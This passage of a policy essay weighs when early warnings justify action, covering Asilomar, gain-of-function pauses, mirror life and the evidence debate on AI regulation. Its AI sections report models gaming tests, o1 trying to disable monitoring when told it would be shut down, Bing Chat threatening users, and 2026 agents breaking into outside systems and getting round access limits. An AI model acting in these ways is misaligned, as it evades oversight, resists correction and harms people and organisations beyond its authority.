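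A warning can also look false afterwards because governments acted on it and prevented the harm. Researchers can check whether this happened by looking at places that did nothing. Countries that did not vaccinate against swine flu in 1976 had no epidemic either, so vaccination does not explain why there was none. The wheat breeding behind India's larger harvests began in Mexico in the 1940s, and India imported the new seed in bulk in 1966, two years before Ehrlich's book. These dates cast doubt on the claim, sometimes made by his admirers, that warnings like his helped to prevent the famine by prompting better farming.

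Cheap mistakes are forgotten too. If a ministry pays for two years of tests on a suspected chemical, finds nothing and closes the file, hardly anyone will write a book about it. People mostly remember false alarms that led to an expensive or harmful response, and these make an ordinary false alarm seem more expensive or harmful than it is.

### Measures that can be undone

The flu vaccine and the vasectomy both worked in the narrow sense that one produced immunity and the other prevented births. A government that asked only whether it had a workable remedy could have approved both programmes. It also needed to ask how likely the danger was, what the remedy would do to people if the danger never came, and whether people could refuse it.

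The measures differed in how easily a government could undo them. It can remove a warning label or leave vaccine in a refrigerator, but it cannot take back an injection, and vasectomies are difficult and sometimes impossible to reverse. If the government is wrong about the danger, a measure that is easy to undo mainly wastes money, while one that is not can leave people permanently injured. Hansen and Tickner note that having alternatives also limits the damage. The long reluctance to approve food irradiation had little effect on consumers, because producers could make food safer through better hygiene.

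Even a measure that officials can reverse may stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, but their own cases are mixed. The United States kept the warning on saccharin until 2000, 23 years after imposing it, and the pause in new approvals for food irradiation lasted well over a decade. The swine flu programme ended within months, largely because its organisers had built an unusually good system for detecting side effects. A fixed review date, as in the ozone treaty, would help. It would also help if officials asked, before starting, what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be. Alexander raised this question, and Neustadt and Fineberg turned it into advice for future health secretaries.

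Keeping a measure reversible can also lead to deaths if the warning is right. In the 1957 pandemic, clinics had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before the large outbreaks began. Leading sceptics of the 1976 programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months if swine flu had reappeared. That might have been fast enough for a slow epidemic, but a fast one would have killed people before the vaccine reached clinics.

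## Can scientists ask for a halt while a remedy is sought?

Scientists who warn of a danger but have no remedy can ask for a moratorium, so that nobody adds to the danger while others look for a remedy. Molecular biologists did this in 1974 with recombinant DNA, which they make by joining DNA from different organisms.

### The Berg letter

Researchers usually put the new DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that copies it. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he postponed the experiment in 1971 after colleagues objected. In 1973 other scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and in April 1974 Berg gathered a small group in Massachusetts to draft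 a reply.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before using other animal DNA.

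Berg's group admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that hardly any experimental data existed. They also accepted that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. So the warning met neither the evidence nor the remedy requirement.

The halt was to last until scientists had either a better evaluation of the hazards or a remedy, meaning adequate methods to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

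Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This can only apply to open research. During the 1970s the Soviet Union was building up a secret weapons programme that tried to make germs resistant to antibiotics, and the letter in *Science* calling for the moratorium had no effect on it.

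### Containment as a remedy

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California. Nearly all of them agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if each experiment had enough containment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that the containment should match the estimated risk. They described four levels of risk, from minimal to high. Ordinary good laboratory practice was enough for the lowest level, while the highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the outgoing air. They wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

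The conference also endorsed biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 combined the two approaches. For example, a scientist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA could use either a maximum-security laboratory with a weakened bacterium or a less secure laboratory with an even safer one. A strain counted as weakened only if no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could pass on the new DNA outside the laboratory.

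Nobody had such a bacterium when the scientists met at Asilomar. Roy Curtiss and his team at the University of Alabama spent roughly a year making one. It could not build its cell wall without a nutrient missing from the gut. Many experiments had to wait for it, so the guidelines worked a little like technology-forcing regulation.

The evidence came later. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the altered bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

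The hazard turned out to be far smaller than Berg's group had feared, and James Watson later regretted signing the letter. But the full halt lasted only seven months, and scientists could resume their experiments afterwards, so it did much less harm than the swine flu programme.

### Why the halt held, and who was left out

Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and most of the American ones depended on NIH money. Scientists had little reason to risk a grant for a few months' lead. Several of the letter's signers were leaders in the field and were giving up experiments of their own, which made the request more credible. Commercial pressure hardly existed, since Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, did not exist until 1976.

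The halt also had a clear task and an approximate end date. Scientists were waiting for a conference and then for guidelines, not for someone to declare the technique safe.

Critics of Asilomar object mostly to the topics and people the organisers left out. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and concentrated on accidents. That made agreement easier, but the guidelines dealt only with careless researchers, not malicious ones. Nearly everyone who voted was a scientist with an interest in resuming the work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it.

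Kennedy had a point, and events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that involving the public need not have done any harm. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study the matter. After months of hearings the board recommended allowing the research with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

The Scientist describes the Asilomar meeting as contentious but says that people generally regarded it and its guidelines as a success. In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha warned against using Asilomar as a model for gene editing, because it had let scientists decide which risks the public was allowed to worry about. In February 2025 a fiftieth-anniversary conference at the same site included biological weapons and organisms designed for release on its agenda, and the organisers invited many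 more people from outside the laboratory. That answers some of the criticism, but a larger conference still isn't a democratic body.

### The pause on virus experiments

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such "gain-of-function" experiments showed which wild viruses to watch for. Opponents feared an altered virus would escape. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop the experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year.

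In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It did so after several accidents at government laboratories that year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax bacteria that it wrongly believed were dead, and forgotten vials of smallpox had been found in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus. None of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. They showed that mistakes happen even in good laboratories, but better safety rules for all laboratories would have been a more direct response.

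The pause stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them. Meanwhile, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits and asked an advisory board for recommendations. The study could not establish how likely a disaster was. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated in 2014 that each laboratory doing this work had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, calculated that a virus would escape from his laboratory and start to spread less than once in billions of years.

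The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The department reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years. The pause had led to a useful review procedure, but not to a remedy like Curtiss's weakened bacteria, which had made the experiments themselves safer. Perhaps no remedy was available, because scientists wanted to study the very property that made the viruses dangerous.

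The procedure did not end the dispute about the size of the risk. In July 2026, twelve years after the first temporary funding pause, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers a wide range of work that makes a biological agent more harmful and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review borderline projects first. The NIH said in a notice about the policy that projects it had identified as potentially dangerous would remain paused until it had set its own rules. Some specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) argue that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

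### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

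Scientists warned about mirror organisms in *Science* as early as 1992, with little effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chinese and European funders also supported related work.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues gave a more detailed warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They argued that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The danger comes from how living things recognise each other. Immune cells, for example, cut up a bacterium's proteins and display the pieces to trigger a response, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead the body to produce antibodies. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not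 infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them.

Mirror bacteria could not use some ordinary food because it has the wrong handedness. However, common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on simple nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think soil, water and animals' bodies contain enough of these for mirror bacteria to grow. If they are right, mirror bacteria might spread like an invasive species and keep exposing people, crops and wildlife to infection.

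Weakened bacteria were the remedy at Asilomar, but Adamala and colleagues do not think that weakening mirror bacteria would be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive without the chemical, and a competent biologist could deliberately remove the safeguard. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deliver them to every forest and ocean while the bacteria were spreading and evolving. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly concludes that protecting people would be extremely difficult and protecting every affected species probably impossible.

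The 38 researchers therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Berg letter would also have let its halt end once there was a good method of containment. The 38 researchers wanted governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also proposed that scientists not be allowed to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

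### How people have responded since 2024

Some of the scientists who gave the warning had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, had worked towards one but stopped once she understood the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Two of her co-authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. After the 2025 Asilomar meeting, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

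Institutions have moved more slowly, and in different ways. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have ruled out funding mirror organisms, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people could misuse. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can cross them.

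The United States may have taken the firmest government measure so far. A footnote in its July 2026 policy lists creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so no federal money can go to it. But the policy does not stop private companies from paying for the work, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to do so.

Specialists met in Singapore in September 2026 to discuss mirror life, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report by KZ24. The meeting does not seem to have led to binding international rules. RAND, an American research institute, advises the United States to start by working with other scientific powers, especially China. Its paper *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would be unworkable and destabilising because the materials and skills are available around the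 world.

Not everyone accepts the warning. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that a living mirror bacterium would be "an enormous leap" from today's chemistry and that nobody knows whether it could survive outside controlled conditions. Another expert in the article dismissed the threat because nobody has come close to making such a bacterium. That is a good reason not to panic, but it does not show that a mirror bacterium would be harmless. A ban would also require scientists to give up less now, while nobody can build one.

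The science offers better grounds for doubt. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but Ireland describes the evidence on immunity as less certain. The immune system also recognises certain cell-surface sugars whose handedness varies between species, so it might still partly detect a mirror microbe. KZ24 reports that British scientific advisers noted a mirror structure might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Much of the institutional concern also comes from a single analysis. The WHO document draws heavily on the 2024 paper, and a nonprofit that works with the paper's authors requested the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). When several institutions repeat the analysis, that should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

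Scientists can test part of the case without building anything alive. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher in London, wants laboratories to check whether immune cells respond to mirror molecules. The results could considerably weaken or strengthen the warning, but they could not fully settle how a complete mirror bacterium would behave in a forest. The only direct test would be to make one. If scientists never find "compelling evidence", the halt will in practice be permanent.

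People also disagree about where the ban should begin. The hardest question concerns a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the cell's machine for making proteins. It would help chemists produce useful molecules, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, but told Ireland that he could accept it if scientists never put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell. Others think the ban should cover making the ribosome at all.

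### When a halt can stand in for a remedy

If everyone refrained from making mirror bacteria, the risk from them would disappear. Little would be lost, because chemists have other ways to make mirror molecules. A ban that held would therefore be a remedy in the ordinary sense, and "do not fund this, and do not allow it" is a complete answer to a politician who asks what to do. Removing most other dangers would require people to give up much more, as ending the use of coal would have in 1965.

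Whether such a ban would hold depends on how many people have to comply and for how long. Suppose that ten laboratories could do a forbidden experiment and that each has a 1 percent chance of going ahead in any year. The chance that all of them wait for six months is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. If 20 such laboratories have to wait for 30 years, the chance is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. For it to be 95 percent again, each laboratory's chance of going ahead would have to fall to about 1 in 12,000 a year. The calculation treats the laboratories as independent, though one that broke the halt would probably encourage others. Even so, it shows why the good behaviour of biologists in 1974 is weak evidence that a halt could last for decades.

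Someone who went ahead despite a halt might also fail. Making a mirror bacterium would take years of difficult work and unusual materials, which gives other people time to notice. Adamala and colleagues want to make sure that anyone who tries would still face several hard and expensive steps, and they suggest monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. A halt would need far more policing if one person could do the work in a weekend.

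The forbidden act also has to be specific enough for an outsider to recognise. Biologists could tell whether an experiment fell under the Berg letter, and "do not build a mirror organism" is just as clear. "Do not do research that might help someone build one" is much less clear and could stop a lot of harmless chemistry.

A temporary halt needs a task whose completion can end it, someone responsible for that task, and money to fund it. The halt must not block that work. Setting a review date, as the ozone treaty did, also helps because a prolonged halt can do harm. In 1978, scientists used recombinant DNA to make human insulin in bacteria. If the 1974 halt had continued indefinitely for lack of perfect evidence, people with diabetes would have missed out on this insulin without knowing it.

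A permanent halt does not need a task, but people must be able to do without the activity. The halt must also bind those who never agreed to it, including private firms and other countries, and this is the weakest part of the arrangements for mirror life. Proposals to pause or pace AI face the same tests, with much more money at stake. Governments can most easily establish such a halt while nobody has the technology, no company has invested in it and a rival would gain little by cheating. The evidence for the danger is also weakest then, so a government that waits for better proof may have more laboratories to persuade.

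## How much evidence is asked of AI safety research before governments act?

Biologists asked for a ban on mirror life before anyone could make it, but people who warn about advanced AI want governments to regulate a large industry that already exists. Since 2024, a common reply to them has been that AI policy should be "evidence-based". Almost everyone accepts that evidence matters, but they disagree about how much a government needs for a given measure and who has to produce it.

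### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest and most expensive AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required developers to be able to turn such models off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

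In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He also wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", which people often cite as a demand for proof of harm despite these statements.

Most of his specific objections were to the remedy. The bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them, although a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. It also applied regardless of whether anyone was using a system in a risky setting. He feared it would give the public "a false sense of security", and Adam Thierer later said much the same of mandated standards. Evidence about which models were dangerous might have answered these objections, but more proof that AI could cause a catastrophe would not have.

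The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leading AI experts had helped to write it and denied that it lacked an empirical basis. The office added that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary commitments. Newsom pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. California was willing to legislate on harms people had already seen, but not yet on a predicted one.

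### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They thought major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

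They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 novices could find working instructions for a weapon with a search engine, and 12 in 1,000 could do so with a chatbot. The marginal risk is then 2 in 1,000. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old dangers, but it does little to lower estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, because search engines pose no such risk to subtract.

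Bommasani and colleagues did not say which policies count as highly committal or how high the standard should be. Following the argument about inductive risk, a duty to publish test results presumably needs less evidence than a ban. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible events, such as a model gaining a specific dangerous ability, to policy responses agreed in advance. People who disagree about when an ability will appear could still agree on what to do if it does.

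Soon after the veto, the newsletter Transformer pointed out that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that some AI safety researchers had already proposed. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse. Transformer thought it was too early to write specific triggers into law, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for or how to test for them. It wanted the law to make companies write their own commitments and keep them. It also distrusted people who call for evidence but will not say what evidence would lead them to act. Asking people to specify that evidence is a good test of their sincerity, which the cigarette companies would have failed.

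### Can anyone put a number on AI catastrophe?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more fundamental objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, so anyone whose forecast supports the restriction has to justify the probability they give. They consider three ways to justify it and think all of them fail.

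A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases, as an insurer does from the accident records of similar drivers. But AI has never caused human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different to help. A forecaster can also use theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how size relates to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Without similar past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only personal judgement.

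Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 percent or more. The median among forecasters with good records on other questions was 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

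Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records, the natural basis for deciding whom to trust, cannot show who exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second will badly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, an evaluator would need roughly 100 million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that the first is better.

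That figure depends heavily on how the forecasters are compared. They differ on only 1 question in 100, and because they answer different questions, that difference is hard to tell from luck. If they answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under the same scoring rule. So a habit of exaggerating rare risks can be detected. But someone who is good at judging the risk of rare earthquakes or bank failures may not be good at judging the risk from AI, and the essay's argument on that point is strong.

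Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and adopt measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be so confident about the effect of restrictions if the risk is so uncertain. They answered, in part, that people who want to limit others' freedom bear the burden of proof. This is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk, and people endangered by a company's product could just as well demand a justification from the company.

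### Who decides what evidence exists?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the available evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it alone will neglect some risks.

The available evidence about AI risks can mislead people, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. For example, they can readily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice in its associations often survives the training and is harder to detect. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful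 missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986.

Some AI researchers also have financial ties to technology companies. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them. The 2024 paper on evidence-based policy had 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five of them had company ties that the paper did not list. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of several AI firms. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not specify which.

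They should have disclosed those ties. But a researcher who once took a company grant is not necessarily wrong, and the 88 percent probably includes both people who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings. Bias can also make the risk look larger. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes a disaster seem more plausible to them. They also suggest that people who already expect an AI catastrophe may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Selective disclosure is the most serious of these problems because outsiders can repeat a biased study but cannot read a report that a company withholds.

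Casper and his co-authors argue that how much a government should do while AI is poorly understood depends on the type of rule. Poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive limits on what developers may do. But it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because rules on documentation and disclosure produce the missing evidence. Casper and his co-authors list fifteen such measures. If a registration rule covers too many companies, they say, the result is some unnecessary paperwork.

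Some companies fear that the information they disclose would later be used to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded politicians, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They probably underestimate the burden of paperwork a little, since it is heavier for a small firm than for Google. But their basic argument is sound, because a government that requires strong evidence before it makes companies disclose anything may never get that evidence.

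### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations. The speakers all want better evidence before anyone acts, and it is hard to tell them apart. One is a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965. Another is the physicist Fred Singer, who argued against action on the climate in a 1990 paper. The third quotation comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed SB 1047.

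The quiz is clever, but similar wording does not show similar motives. Anyone who thinks a risk is unproven will say so in much the same words, whether honest or not and whether right or wrong. The American Chemical Society was wrong when it talked this way about CFC spray cans, but someone who did so about swine flu in 1976 would have been right. A fair quiz would include people who were right. The paper itself warns against using quotations out of context to draw conclusions about supporters of evidence-based policy.

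The evidence on tobacco was also much stronger, because researchers had measured the harm by 1965. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The Surgeon General had reached his conclusion about lung cancer the year before the doctor testified, so anyone who still asked for evidence was overlooking a great deal of it. When Lofgren and her colleagues wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind SB 1047 addressed, nobody had observed an AI catastrophe, so they were not denying a measured harm, though they may have been wrong to oppose the bill.

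Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before they could observe much of it. ExxonMobil's researchers projected future warming quite accurately, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. AI companies would be doing the same if they publicly denied dangers they knew about. Some may be hiding things, but several leading developers have warned publicly that their products could be extremely dangerous.

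The California report, which Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, is more cautious about these comparisons. It states explicitly that they are not meant to suggest that AI companies have the motives of tobacco or oil companies. It draws the more modest lesson that a company knows more than anyone else about the risks of its product, so someone independent has to check what the company says. The report calls this "trust but verify".

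The paper's third main case is the internet, whose designers built it for a small group of people who trusted each other. Researchers called for better security as early as the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were very hard to remove. The paper concludes that governments should act while a technology's basic design can still change. Its account of the cost of failing to do so is less careful. It puts the damage at millions of dollars a year and, in the next sentence, puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which in the United States would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

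Bommasani and colleagues add some examples with better outcomes, such as seat belts. The United States required them in new cars from 1968, and cars remained useful. But the California report has the same selection problem as the European Environment Agency's collections. None of the report's cases is a false alarm, so they cannot show how often an early warning about a new technology is right.

### More agreement than the argument suggests

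In July 2025 the 17 researchers behind the 2024 paper, joined by three who had worked on the California report, published a fuller version of their position. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, as the tobacco industry did. This time they also listed their ties to companies. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because companies' terms of service can expose them to bans or lawsuits.

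Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same things. Both groups would introduce disclosure rules on today's evidence, and both accept that there may be good reason to wait for more before setting tighter limits. Casper and colleagues would use the amount of computation to decide which companies a disclosure rule covers, at least until governments can judge the risks directly, but the other group is wary of relying on that measure. Neither group says how much evidence would justify a ban, or even a licence.

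There is no agreed way to settle that question. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, says that no established process exists for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy. He suggests that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should create one modelled on the United Nations' climate panel, whose authors discuss their disagreements rather than vote and use standard terms to report how likely something is. He recognises that the conference depends heavily on industry money and cites Casper and his co-authors on the problem. Such a process would help politicians know what experts agree on. But the climate panel dates from 1988, and governments that had its reports still argued for decades over the cost of acting.

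### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say the evidence dilemma arises because AI systems gain new abilities faster than researchers can find out how those abilities affect society. A government that acts early may therefore adopt useless or even harmful measures, but an earlier edition warned that if it waits, a sudden leap in capabilities may make the risk impossible to reduce.

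The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others because the evidence varies so much. The table shows how Bengio and colleagues described the evidence for each risk in February 2026.

| Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Well-documented harm, but little systematic data on how common or severe it is |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI; nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
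| Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices, and added safeguards |
| Lost jobs | No effect on overall employment, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations |
| Loss of control | Beyond the systems of the time, though relevant abilities were improving |

A government that insisted on documented harm would act on the first two risks and ignore the last, which could be the worst. Documented evidence of a complete loss of control would come too late to use, though many people would see nothing wrong with putting the documented risks first.

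Waiting also has value only if it brings better information, as the work on option value showed, and with AI this is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer's tests might therefore miss a model's dangerous ability. If this gets worse, a government that waits a year could know less about the newest models than it now knows about current ones. Other evidence, such as incident records, will still accumulate, but only if somebody has to report the incidents.

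California's next law shows that the evidence a government needs depends heavily on the measure it is considering. Bommasani and colleagues observed that the evidence grew noticeably in the nine months after the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test in their field. Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In one experiment, researchers made it appear to OpenAI's o1 model that it was being monitored and would be shut down, and it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases.

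On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. The new evidence may have influenced him, but SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047, so its passage does not show that the evidence had become strong enough for him to sign the earlier bill.

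### What happened when stronger evidence arrived

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The developers could still stop the agents, so this was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, but it did happen outside the laboratory. If governments had been waiting mainly for evidence, they should have acted soon afterwards.

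The companies acted before governments did. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted some outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved a model planned for October that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

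The American federal government did much less. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor for each company and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, but OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach cannot have prompted the investigation, which Axios reported had already begun (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, September 2026). Congress had not passed the AI Kill Switch Act. The British government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced systems.

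In mid-September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios, and two weeks later he promised never to "stifle" the technology. He objected mainly to the rules themselves rather than to weak evidence, so more evidence about what AI agents can do would not necessarily change his mind.

California and New York had already gone further than Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both states legislated on weaker evidence than Congress had by the autumn of 2026. Their politicians evidently had a different view of how much evidence a disclosure law needs, or of whether such a law was worth having at all.

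This is only a rough test. A few months is a short time for a legislature, and the ozone treaty came more than two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The companies' own pauses may also have made a law seem less urgent. And the evidence did change what developers did and probably helped bring about the accord. Still, a lack of evidence seems not to have been the only obstacle. Politicians also disagreed about whether government should restrain the industry, and some people, like Thierer, doubted the proposed measures would work.

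### Why some people remain unpersuaded

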